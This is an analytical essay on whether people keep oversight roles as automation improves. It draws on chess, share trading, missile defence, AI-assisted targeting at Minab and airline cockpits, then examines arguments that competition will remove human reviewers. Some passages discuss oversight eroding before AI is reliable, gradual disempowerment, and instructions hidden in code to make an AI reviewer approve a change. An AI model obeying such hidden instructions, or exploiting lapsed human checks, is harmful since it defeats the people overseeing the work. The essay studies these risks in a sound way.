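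Interviews can help explain the changes recorded in usage logs. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic conducted 66 interviews at 58 businesses that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. This supports the suggestion that part of the human delay comes from how companies organise work. But all the businesses were Anthropic's customers, and firms that had tried Claude and given it up would have described different experiences.

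Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said that it had shrunk. The researchers, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, conclude that when AI speeds up the early stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

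That pattern fits the weak-link models, but a growing backlog is also compatible with faster science. If a laboratory's scientists used to think of ten hypotheses a month and test eight, and now think of thirty and test twelve, their backlog grows nine times as fast even though they test 50% more. The survey doesn't separate delays caused by people from those caused by equipment, materials or experiments that take months. It also doesn't show whether the extra hypotheses were worth testing, which depends on how well scientists, or AI systems, choose what to investigate.

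## Case histories from chess, trading, weapons and airliners

Logs of AI agents go back only a year or two, too short a time to show whether people keep their roles as machines improve. Chess players, share traders, air defence crews and airline pilots have worked with machines for decades. Many of those machines would not count as AI today, but in each field somebody had to decide what to leave to people once the machines were faster or more accurate.

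### Chess

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov writes that he would have liked his chances in a rematch, but that it was clearly only a matter of time before computers were superior. In June 1998, in León, Spain, he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov played each other with a computer beside each of them. The players chose the plans and used the programs to catch tactical errors. They drew 3–3, whereas Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier in fast games without computers.

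Kasparov explained the result by saying that the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculation. Six games are too few to establish this. The match also could not show whether the human added anything to the computer's play, because neither man played against a computer working alone.

An online "freestyle" tournament in 2005 came closer to a test, because people could enter with any computers they liked and computers could enter without people. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), the winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers and beat teams of strong grandmasters. Their ratings were 1685 and 1398, while a grandmaster's is usually 2500 or more. If D is the difference between two ratings, the weaker player can expect this share of the points:

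1/(1 + 10^(D/400)).

Without a computer, Cramton could therefore have expected less than one point from a hundred games against a 2500-rated opponent.

Kasparov attributed the victory to method. *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* quotes him crediting the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions. On this account, they contributed little chess judgment of their own but decided which positions the computers should analyze and for how long, much as an engineer divides her attention among several coding agents. He also reports that a strong player with an ordinary laptop was too good for Hydra, a chess supercomputer.

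The tournament became a standard example of synergy, although in later experiments on other tasks, human-AI pairs did worse on average than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. It was a single event, and nobody entered the same three computers without the two amateurs. At a similar event in 2014, mixed teams won 53 games and chess programs playing alone won 42, according to Kelly's book *The Inevitable* (2016). Those totals do not show how many entrants of each kind took part or how good their computers were.

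One alternative is to grade the moves instead of counting wins, as the computer scientist Kenneth Regan set out to do in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. The grades have to come from a chess engine. Stockfish's evaluations tended to be 50–60% higher than those of an older engine, Rybka, for the same position, so Regan had to convert them to a common scale. An engine will also mark down a good move if it misses what makes the move good, and these are the moves where a person could add the most.

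Evidence on modern engines comes mainly from correspondence chess, where players may take days over a move and use any software they like, so human judgment matters much more than speed. But most games now end in a draw. According to The Spectator Australia, stronger players draw more often because they make fewer mistakes. In the 1886 world championship match, 75% of the games had a winner, compared with less than 25% of the classical games in Magnus Carlsen's five championship matches. In the top correspondence events, about 82% of games were drawn between 2010 and 2013, and about 97% by 2019. In the final that ended in October 2022, only the last-placed player won or lost more than two games, according to a forum discussion, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*. Some of the games he lost were level when they ended, so he may have lost them for reasons unrelated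 to the chess.

With so many draws, a person's contribution could be real and still almost invisible. Suppose 97% of games are drawn and one player wins all the others. That player scores

0.97 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.515

points a game, which corresponds to a lead of only about ten rating points.

Edwards's own account suggests that a person may still matter in choosing the kind of game to play, before any engine chooses a move. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) says the new neural-network engines changed everything. For one game in the final, he chose an opening partly because his opponent had previously responded to it inaccurately, and partly because it let him manoeuvre for a long time behind fixed pawns. But every player in these events is a person with an engine, so the results compare one human-AI pair with another. A match between an engine alone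 and the same engine with Edwards picking its openings would better test what he adds.

People have kept their place in chess because organisers decide who may play. Tournaments for people ban engines, engine championships run without people, and correspondence chess lets players use engines. Tournaments for people continued after engines became stronger because spectators and players wanted a contest between people. A company that buys software or sells shares usually cares only about the result, so the survival of human chess is weak evidence that people will keep their roles in business.

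### From dealers to trading programs

In share trading, a slow person loses money directly to a fast machine. Suppose a dealer offers shares at $10.01 and news makes them worth $10.05. She needs at least a fifth of a second to react, and longer to decide on a new price. A program that reads the news in a thousandth of a second buys her shares at the old price before she can change it, and she loses four cents a share. A firm that waited for a person to approve each new price would lose money this way repeatedly.

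Firms therefore stopped using people to carry out individual trades, and regulators made the change easier. From 2007, American rules protected an exchange's best price only if other traders could accept it automatically, which put slower trading floors at a disadvantage. According to Byrnes's 2017 article in *MIT Technology Review*, Goldman Sachs employed 600 people to trade shares at its New York headquarters in 2000 and two in 2017. About 200 computer engineers supported the programs that had replaced the traders.

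People still chose what the programs should do, and on 6 May 2010 one such choice contributed to a crash. An investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm could have sold them as a single block, through a broker, or with the trader managing the sale personally. The trader instead used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale finished within 20 minutes. Earlier that year, the firm had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts partly by hand.

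The 9% rule was based on the assumption that high volume meant many buyers. If 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 9,000 in the next. If fast traders then pass those contracts back and forth among themselves, volume may double, and the program sells 18,000 even though no new buyer has appeared. Something like this happened in one 14-second period, when high-frequency trading firms exchanged more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their own holdings.

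MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that the Dow Jones index lost nearly 1,000 points in the crash before recovering to close down 348. According to Finextra's *Flash in the pan?*, an outline of the official findings, important traders withdrew from the market, and some securities then traded at absurd prices, a few of them for a cent.

An automatic rule at the exchange ended the fall in the E-mini by stopping trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover when trading resumed. A person can read about 20 words in five seconds, so few people can have reconsidered their view of the market. The pause probably worked by interrupting the selling while buy orders collected. People needed far longer to find out what had happened. CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the regulator's index of its findings, dates the full report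 to 30 September, nearly five months after the crash. The explanation is still contested. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty to related offences.

Two years later, a missed check led to a large loss at Knight Capital, one of the largest American share-trading firms. An employee installed new code on seven of the firm's eight servers and left an old program on the eighth. Nobody reviewed the installation, and the firm's procedures did not require a review. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the old program began sending erroneous orders. The firm's systems had sent 97 warning emails before the opening, but nobody acted on them. During the emergency, staff removed the new code from the seven correct servers, which then began to malfunction too. Knight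 lost about $460 million in 45 minutes, or $170,000 a second.

Knight lost more because people responded slowly, but two people could have prevented the loss the day before by checking eight servers. Responding faster would not have made the firm safer without that kind of check.

Most machine-speed events are over before anyone could respond. Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. They defined a crash as at least ten consecutive price falls totalling more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, and a spike as the equivalent rise. They found 18,520 events, or about 14 per trading day across the market. They interpret the shortest ones as the product of trading programs interacting without people. The count does not establish this, because a single large order,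 possibly placed by a person, can push a price through ten levels if few offers are waiting. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) traced most of the small crashes they studied to one type of order, which traders use to buy or sell at several exchanges at once.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops trading when prices have moved by a set amount, which gives people time to catch up with the machines by reading the news, telephoning clients or switching off a faulty program. American exchanges introduced circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. Now, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 normally stops all share trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it again, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. Someone reading at the average speed can read about 3,600 words in 15 minutes.

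The market-wide circuit breakers did not trigger in the flash crash because the first threshold was then a 10% fall in the Dow, and the index fell slightly less than that. Regulators later lowered the threshold and added limits for individual stocks. A large company's stock can usually trade no more than 5% above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for at least five minutes.

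Extra time does not guarantee calmer decisions. In January 2016, China introduced circuit breakers that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The 5% pause gave investors a reason to sell quickly, before a 7% fall closed the market. The breakers shut the market twice in four days, and the authorities then suspended them.

Circuit breakers are a form of anticipatory oversight, since people set the limits beforehand. Since 2010, an American rule has also required brokers to set limits that automatically block an order if it would exceed a client's credit or looks like a mistake. Knight was the first firm the regulator penalised under this rule. Because of competition, people in trading no longer approve trades, but in most cases they still design the strategies and set limits on them.

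We cannot tell from trading whether the planner's role will last. A trading firm can score a strategy within days by how much money it makes, so the planner's job is easier to automate there than in, for example, deciding what an online shop should build. We also cannot tell from the history of trading how many firms lost money by automating too early, because those firms tend to disappear from the record.

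### Patriot and the shootdowns of 2003

Missile defence is another contest in which the opponent sets the pace. A missile that travels 1.5 kilometres a second covers 60 kilometres in 40 seconds. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on the US Army's Patriot air defence system for more than 35 years, recounts how the Army dealt with this time pressure. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only when an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it.

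The Army took the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft and other objects that it can misidentify. When the Army first issued Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud missiles left crews too little time to control each interception. The Army emerged from the war confident in the automatic mode and then reduced its crews' training and experience, though Hawley had warned in a 1992 paper that monitoring an automated system takes more skill than people expect.

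During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, two of the Patriot missile system's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. With so few engagements, the underlying error rate could have been anywhere between 2% and 52%. In the first case, the system classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defence.

Commanders then improvised a human check by leaving Patriot in automatic mode but putting its launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched near the missile's predicted position and found an American F-18.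 The officer was the last check before firing, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

After this the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, barred them from firing without approval from a higher headquarters, even in self-defence. Hawley judges that this took Patriot out of the fight, since a ballistic missile usually arrives before anyone can obtain approval, and that it was luck that Iraq launched no more of them. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017. The American military was thus willing to give up much of a weapon's speed, at least in a war it was winning and when the remaining threat was small.

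Hawley argues that a large salvo of missiles would overwhelm people who had to approve every shot, and that crews can also do harm by trusting the machine too little. He complains that organisations keep a person at the console without the training to intervene. He writes that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system "a de facto fully automated system". He had predicted the accidents and led the Army's study of their human causes, which gives him some stake in this explanation but also unusually direct knowledge of the crews.

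Keeping a person in charge of firing has not prevented similar errors. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of operators in air defence, discusses the Patriot accidents alongside three cases in which air defences shot down airliners. In one of these, the crew of an American warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 after mistaking it for an attacking fighter, killing 290 people. The ship's system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The shootdowns do not establish whether a person or a machine makes fewer mistakes in this job, because that would require error rates for both on the same radar tracks.

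### Maven and the school at Minab

AI has shortened the process of choosing which buildings to bomb, even though buildings do not move and the choice need not be made in seconds. The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary, reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. According to *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours.

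A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams had shared the work equally, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. These averages are only a rough guide, since planners usually prepare a list for the first day of a war well in advance. But they show how this middle outcome can arise, in which people keep the final decision and have less time for each one because the number of decisions rises faster than the number of people who can check them.

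On that first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, old images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI.

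凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same findings, gives the sequence in more detail. Analysts had classified the site as military years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military database. Before the strike, some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the target files. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence. The company also says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to *Outlook India*'s *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

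Both accounts can be true. The software may have worked as designed while its users relied on it for a check it was not designed to make. That would be an error of omission, as when the programmers assumed their code was correct because it passed the supplied tests.

It is still unclear how far AI was to blame. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But people have made similar mistakes without AI. In 1999, American planners working from outdated maps and databases bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. At Minab, an analyst had spotted the school seven years before the strike, but the note was in an unconnected system, and a slower process might still have missed it. More time would have helped only if somebody had used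 it to look at recent images.

Outsiders cannot yet check these claims. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's findings in July. The Pentagon had still not released them by late November. Evidence from earlier operations is limited too. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced harm to civilians, and reports that harm increased. But the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year the Maven project began, so comparing the periods before and after cannot isolate the software's effect.

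Central Command has responded to Minab by tightening its procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This is delegated review, and it could work well if the checking software has access to the records that the main database lacked. If it reads only the same outdated files, it will repeat their errors. Commanders could also have reduced the number of targets per day, since no incoming missile forced the pace. They had military reasons to strike quickly, such as hitting Iranian forces before they dispersed, but those reasons apply much less to a fixed site than to a mobile launcher.

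### Why airliners still have two pilots

Autopilots control most of a normal flight, and in 2020 Airbus finished a series of tests in which an A350 taxied, took off and landed by itself using cameras. Cockpit crews have already shrunk as equipment improved. Long-distance airliners in the 1950s often carried five people in the cockpit, but new equipment gradually replaced the radio operator, the navigator and the flight engineer. New airliners have been designed for two pilots since the 1980s.

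Manufacturers have proposed going further with "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, and both would be present for take-off and landing. Airbus and Dassault applied for approval between 2019 and 2022, according to Travel Tomorrow. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether such flights could be as safe as flights with two pilots on duty. In the *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) combine earlier research, interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments, and conclude that nobody can currently demonstrate equal safety.

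The second pilot mainly reviews the other pilot's work and serves as a reserve. In one simulated flight, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the two pilots corrected the mistake only after the other returned and they worked through the decision together. Software can cross-check predictable tasks, but the researchers found no technical or procedural substitute for a colleague who can question an unusual decision.

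The reserve matters most if the pilot at the controls falls ill. In one simulation study, a colleague took about 90 seconds on average to notice this, and a colleague can also ask questions if something seems odd. The sensors examined were less accurate, especially when a pilot was only partly incapacitated. A colleague who has been asleep is also slow to take over, because grogginess after waking, called sleep inertia, can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes. The aircraft might therefore have to keep itself safe for more than half an hour. The trial procedure barred the waking pilot from decisions for 15 minutes, but most participants in the failure experiment found this hard to obey, particularly when the captain was the one waking. Even a healthy pilot needs a toilet break about every two hours, and the planned solo periods lasted two to two and a half hours.

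These findings do not prove that solo cruising would be more dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems, and some of the experiments involved few pilots. In one experiment, crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just woken up, although that pilot was already back in the cockpit when the fire started. But since the rule requires at least equal safety, the second pilot stays until solo cruising is shown to meet that standard.

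EASA accepted the conclusion for current cockpits and said that new technology must first prove its benefit on flights with two pilots. Starting with two pilots lets the regulator collect evidence about the automation while a person can still correct it. EASA wants a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the crew's alertness. Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* reports that the agency moved its decision back from 2027, and FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit* reports that none is expected before the end of the decade.

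Pilots have organised to keep the two-pilot rule. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, has told the UN's aviation body that the proposal's risks are beyond tolerable levels. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation joined the pilots' campaign, and its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* describes the proposal as cost-cutting presented as progress. The unions would benefit from the rule even if it didn't make flying safer, so the simulator evidence deserves more weight than their statements. But their opposition also makes it harder for a regulator to relax the rule on weak evidence.

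Another reason airlines have not pushed harder is that the second pilot costs money but does not slow the aircraft down. An airline that flew with one pilot would save wages but would not gain the speed advantage that a fast trading program has over a dealer. The savings may also be small. Rutten and colleagues expected little economic benefit from solo cruising unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours. The case therefore cannot show what a regulator would do if the second pilot delayed every flight by an hour.

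### What separates the cases

The table divides the military cases in two, because missile defence and the choice of targets work at very different speeds.

| Case | Speed of the contest | Cost of an error | Who bears it | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence chess | Days per move | A lost game | The player | Organisers allow engines but require a human player |
| Share trading | Thousandths of a second | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars | The firm, sometimes the whole market | Firms may automate within limits and circuit breakers |
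| Missile defence | Seconds to minutes | Lives, whether a crew fires wrongly or fails to fire | Friendly aircrews, civilians and the people under attack | The military sets and changes its own rules |
| Choice of bombing targets | Hours or longer for fixed sites | Lives | Mostly people in the other country | The laws of war, with the military investigating itself |
| Airliners | Minutes to hours during the cruise | Up to several hundred lives | Passengers, crew and people on the ground | An outside regulator requires proof of equal safety |

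The need for speed best explains where people stopped approving individual actions. Trading firms and missile crews moved to automatic operation when waiting for a person meant losing, and nothing comparable happened in the cruise phase of a flight. But speed does not explain the pressure on people who choose bombing targets. They had less time for each decision because the machine could propose more targets and commanders chose to use that capacity.

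Who is harmed by mistakes also seems to matter. Knight's owners bore the losses from its failure, and the firm survived only by selling most of itself to rescuers, so other trading firms had a strong reason to improve their controls without being told. The people killed at Minab had no say in how carefully anyone checked the target list. Passengers have little say over crews either, but a regulator acts for them, and the airline loses an expensive aircraft and its reputation in a crash.

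These factors tend to occur together, so four histories cannot separate their effects. Airliners combine a slow pace, very costly errors and strict regulation, and any of the three might explain why they still have a second pilot. European law offers a partial comparison, because it requires two pilots on every commercial jet and on any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats but allows one on some smaller turboprops. A pilot alone in a small turboprop can also fall ill or choose the wrong airport, and often has less automation to help, yet the law allows that risk for nine passengers and not for 300.

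## The argument that competition removes the human

Trading firms stopped having people approve individual trades because a firm that waited for a person lost money to one that didn't. Several writers on AI expect similar pressure to remove planners and reviewers from much of the economy. Their argument has four premises:

1. The person slows the human-AI system down.
2. AI can plan about as well as the person.
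3. A company that drops the person gains on rivals that keep one.
4. No law, customer or cost is strong enough to prevent this.

If all four premises hold, companies will remove people even where most managers would rather keep them, because managers who refuse will lose business. The premise about planning is needed only to conclude that companies will remove the people who plan. For example, an online shop can stop reviewing its agents' code as long as the unreviewed code is good enough, even if its engineer still chooses every feature.

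### From tool AI to gradual disempowerment

One version of the argument began as a reply to a proposal for making AI safe. In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. Such a "tool AI" calculates which action would best achieve some aim and reports it, leaving the decision to a person. An "agent AI" makes the same calculation and carries out the action itself.

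In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern replies that people would not be content with tools. By Amdahl's law, a trading system in which a person accounts for half the decision time can never become more than twice as fast, however much the program improves. The gain from removing the person also grows as the program improves. Suppose a decision takes two seconds, one for the program and one for the person. Removing the person doubles the speed. Once the program is ten times faster, removing the person makes the system eleven times faster, because a decision takes 0.1 seconds instead of 1.1.

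Gwern concludes that a company may prefer an AI that is worse than the person in many ways but much faster or cheaper. This makes the premise about planning easier to satisfy, because the AI does not have to match the person's judgment if its speed makes up for its mistakes.

The essay's other reason is that agents will become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from and run its own experiments. This is a weaker reason to drop a reviewer, because a coding agent can run unlimited experiments on a private copy of the shop's code and still wait for approval before its change goes live. Gwern also concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". The essay doesn't predict how often that pressure will lead to the human's removal.

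In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom questions whether tool AI would be safer than agent AI. A powerful tool must search through many possible plans, and SuperSummary's study guide to the book describes his concern that this search could find dangerous solutions or begin to behave like an agent. He adds that an agent-like design can make a system more predictable. Both points weaken one reason for resisting competitive pressure, though neither is about competition. The reason is that a company would lose safety by removing the person who approves a tool's plans.

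Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, compares the process to evolution. AI systems vary, developers copy the successful ones, and some designs spread faster than others. In his hypothetical story, people check an AI's output carefully at first. After months or years without a correction, companies remove the checks "in the name of efficiency". A company whose AI has written good advertisements from detailed instructions for a year then asks it only for a new campaign based on past successes. Companies that resist these changes lose out to competitors. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes the same case but draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, so it adds little independent support.

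If an overseer makes no corrections for a year, the AI may have made no mistakes, or the overseer may have stopped looking for them. In Anthropic's test of permission requests, people who had already answered 50 or more requests rejected only about 5% of dangerous commands. A company that judged its AI by how often such people corrected it could mistake an unchecked AI for a reliable one. The process that Hendrycks describes could therefore remove oversight before the AI is reliable enough to work without it.

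In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from companies to whole societies. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind, possibly until they can't compete at all. Training a person takes years, while copying a trained AI takes only computing power. Employers also pay social security contributions for human workers and follow rules on their wages and safety, but few equivalent requirements apply to AI.

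They also describe how expectations could help bring about the result. If companies and workers expect AI to take over a task, they stop investing in the human skill before the AI can do the job. The AI then only has to match the less practised people who remain. Anthropic's shift away from junior hires could have this effect if other employers did the same, although the company said it made the change because it values judgment more.

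Kulveit and colleagues support the premise that nothing will stop the process by arguing that companies enriched by automation will use their money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of automation. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption looks fairly safe for programming and mathematics after the results of 2026, but progress in those fields need not bring equal progress in choosing what a company should do.

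### Two proposals to remove people

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) applies the argument to software. Monperrus believes having agents write code while people must review it is a dead end. Review already takes 10–15% of developers' working hours at large organisations, and developers often wait more than a day for comments on their code. As agents write more code, the queue grows and reviewers approve changes because the code looks correct. The company then loses the speed of AI, and its code still isn't properly checked. He proposes that an independent agent review routine changes instead.

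His description of reviewers under pressure fits the company where human review of pull requests fell from 89% to 68%. But his claim that review of agents' code gives no real assurance goes too far. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 39% of silent faults, and fixing even that share prevents some losses.

The evidence that agents can replace the human reviewer is also indirect. Monperrus cites agents' success on more than 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench, which tests whether they can fix known problems in real software, but a reviewer has to find problems that no one has pointed out. Monperrus writes that human review is already no longer worthwhile, yet he lists a controlled comparison of how many defects agents and people detect as future research. He admits that without that comparison, claims that either is better rest on "proxy evidence".

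He answers several objections to his proposal. An AI reviewer may approve a faulty change without any sign of doubt, so he suggests running several independent agents and requiring them to agree, although this helps only if their errors differ. If the models that write and review the code miss the same security flaws, he would leave security approval to specialist security models. A harder problem is that someone could hide an instruction to approve the change in the code. He acknowledges that no complete defence exists and that human reviewers do not have this weakness. On accountability, he notes that automated tests already block releases without a named person behind each verdict. But a test can only block a change, whereas his proposed agent would also replace the person who approves it.

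In *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks* (2026), the entrepreneur Cheek expects companies to fall behind if they insist that a person make decisions "a machine could have made yesterday", such as those about price changes, delivery routes and customers' questions. In a traditional company, staff summarise information and pass it up through several levels of management, and the market may have changed by the time a decision comes back down. His example of a machine that should act alone is a car's emergency brake, which stops the car before the driver has noticed the danger.

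The brake is a favourable example because engineers can test it thousands of times against a clear standard. A wrong price may lose customers slowly, without anyone tracing the loss to the price. Cheek himself warns of a "reliability tax" when a company first deploys an agent, because checking its output can take longer than doing the work by hand. He advises companies to push through this period, but during it they can't easily tell whether the agent will soon improve or will never be good enough, so some will be wrong to continue.

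Both proposals keep some people involved. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which a named person must be legally accountable. Cheek would keep people where delegating could do serious harm. Both let the company decide which cases qualify.

### When dropping review pays

Suppose that a company with human review completes 100 tasks a day, of which 1% contain an error. Without review it completes 1,000, of which 3% do. Each task earns 1 and each error costs L. Leaving wages aside, the daily profit is 100 − L with review and 1,000 − 30L without it. Dropping review pays if

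1,000 − 30L > 100 − L,

or if L is less than 900/29, which is about 31.

| Cost of one error | Profit with review | Profit without review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 700 |
| 31 | 69 | 70 |
| 50 | 50 | −500 |
| 100 | 0 | −2,000 |

Below the threshold, the company drops review even though its error rate triples and it makes thirty times as many errors, which is Gwern's point about an inferior but faster AI. Above the threshold, competition favours the company that kept the reviewer.

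The threshold rises if other people bear part of the loss. If an error costs 60 in total but the company pays only 30, its profit is 100 a day without review and 70 with it, so it drops the reviewer. With everyone's losses included, unreviewed work produces a net loss of 800 a day, while reviewed work produces a net gain of 40.

Even a company that pays for all its mistakes can misjudge the value of review when disasters are rare. If almost every error costs 12 but one in 10,000 costs 200,000, the average is about 32, just above the threshold, so review is slightly better in the long run. But on a day without a disaster, the company without review earns 640 and its rival with review earns 88. At 30 errors a day, about 47% of companies without review would avoid a disaster for a year of 250 working days. After such a year, investors could easily choose the riskier company, and if it then went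 bankrupt, it would not pay the full cost of its failure.

The example also assumes that customers will buy ten times as much at the same price. If the extra supply halves the price, the threshold also halves, to about 15.5, because each task earns less while an error costs the same. Strong price competition can therefore make unreviewed work less attractive, although the company that uses review might no longer earn enough to pay its reviewer.

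As a third option, the company could complete all 1,000 tasks and have the reviewer check only the 100 riskiest. If those contained half of the 30 errors and she caught two-thirds of them, 20 errors would remain. Ignoring her wages, this is always better than no review, and it is better than full review unless an error costs more than about 47. If the company couldn't identify the risky tasks, she would see only three errors a day and catch two. So competition in this example favours taking the reviewer off most tasks, and whether the company still employs her depends largely on how well it can tell which tasks need her.

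### Whether AI can plan well enough

In the best-known recent figure on AI doing research, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. They did so without help in October, up from 23% in March. The results varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code for running models.

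These figures measure how well agents carry out work that people have already chosen and defined. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that planning made up a small part of what OpenAI's agents did. It describes people deciding what needs doing and several agents taking on limited pieces of it. Anthropic found a similar division of work in its coding sessions. This division could reflect the limits of the agents or the habits of their users.

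Long plans also require more reliability than single tasks. If a project had five tasks, each depending on the one before, an agent with a 46% chance of succeeding at each task would complete the project about 2% of the time, and an agent with a 79% chance would complete it about 31% of the time. The success rate could be far higher if a person checked each result and restarted failed tasks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that long plans have no existing right answer to compare them with, so an agent may build on an early mistake for a long time.

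In mathematics, AI already plans long pieces of work by itself. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a certain kind of logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula holds. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible settings. In 1999, two computer scientists proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with n whatever method is used. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model discovered the result, and a version for the proof checker Lean confirms it. The model found the core algorithm with no human intervention, according to 凤凰网's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026), a Chinese news report.

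Finding such an algorithm took planning in the ordinary sense, because the model had to decide which approaches to pursue and which to abandon. This is strong evidence against the view that AI can only carry out people's plans. But the question had been famous for 27 years, and a computer could check the answer. An engineer deciding whether the shop needs gift cards or a loyalty discount has neither an established question nor a way to check her answer by computer.

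In two other Anthropic projects, people contributed very little except ambition. Anthropic reports that the human input to the first, in number theory, was mostly messages such as "keep going", which seem to have helped Claude get past its initial doubt that it could make progress. Claude had copies of itself look for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch, and it searched 54 papers to check that the result was new. It then recommended that a human number theorist validate the work. In the second project, researchers used Claude to look for weaknesses in encryption methods. The programmer Simon Willison published some of the prompts, in which the researchers repeatedly refused to let the model switch to an easier target and insisted on a result worth publishing (Willison, 2026).

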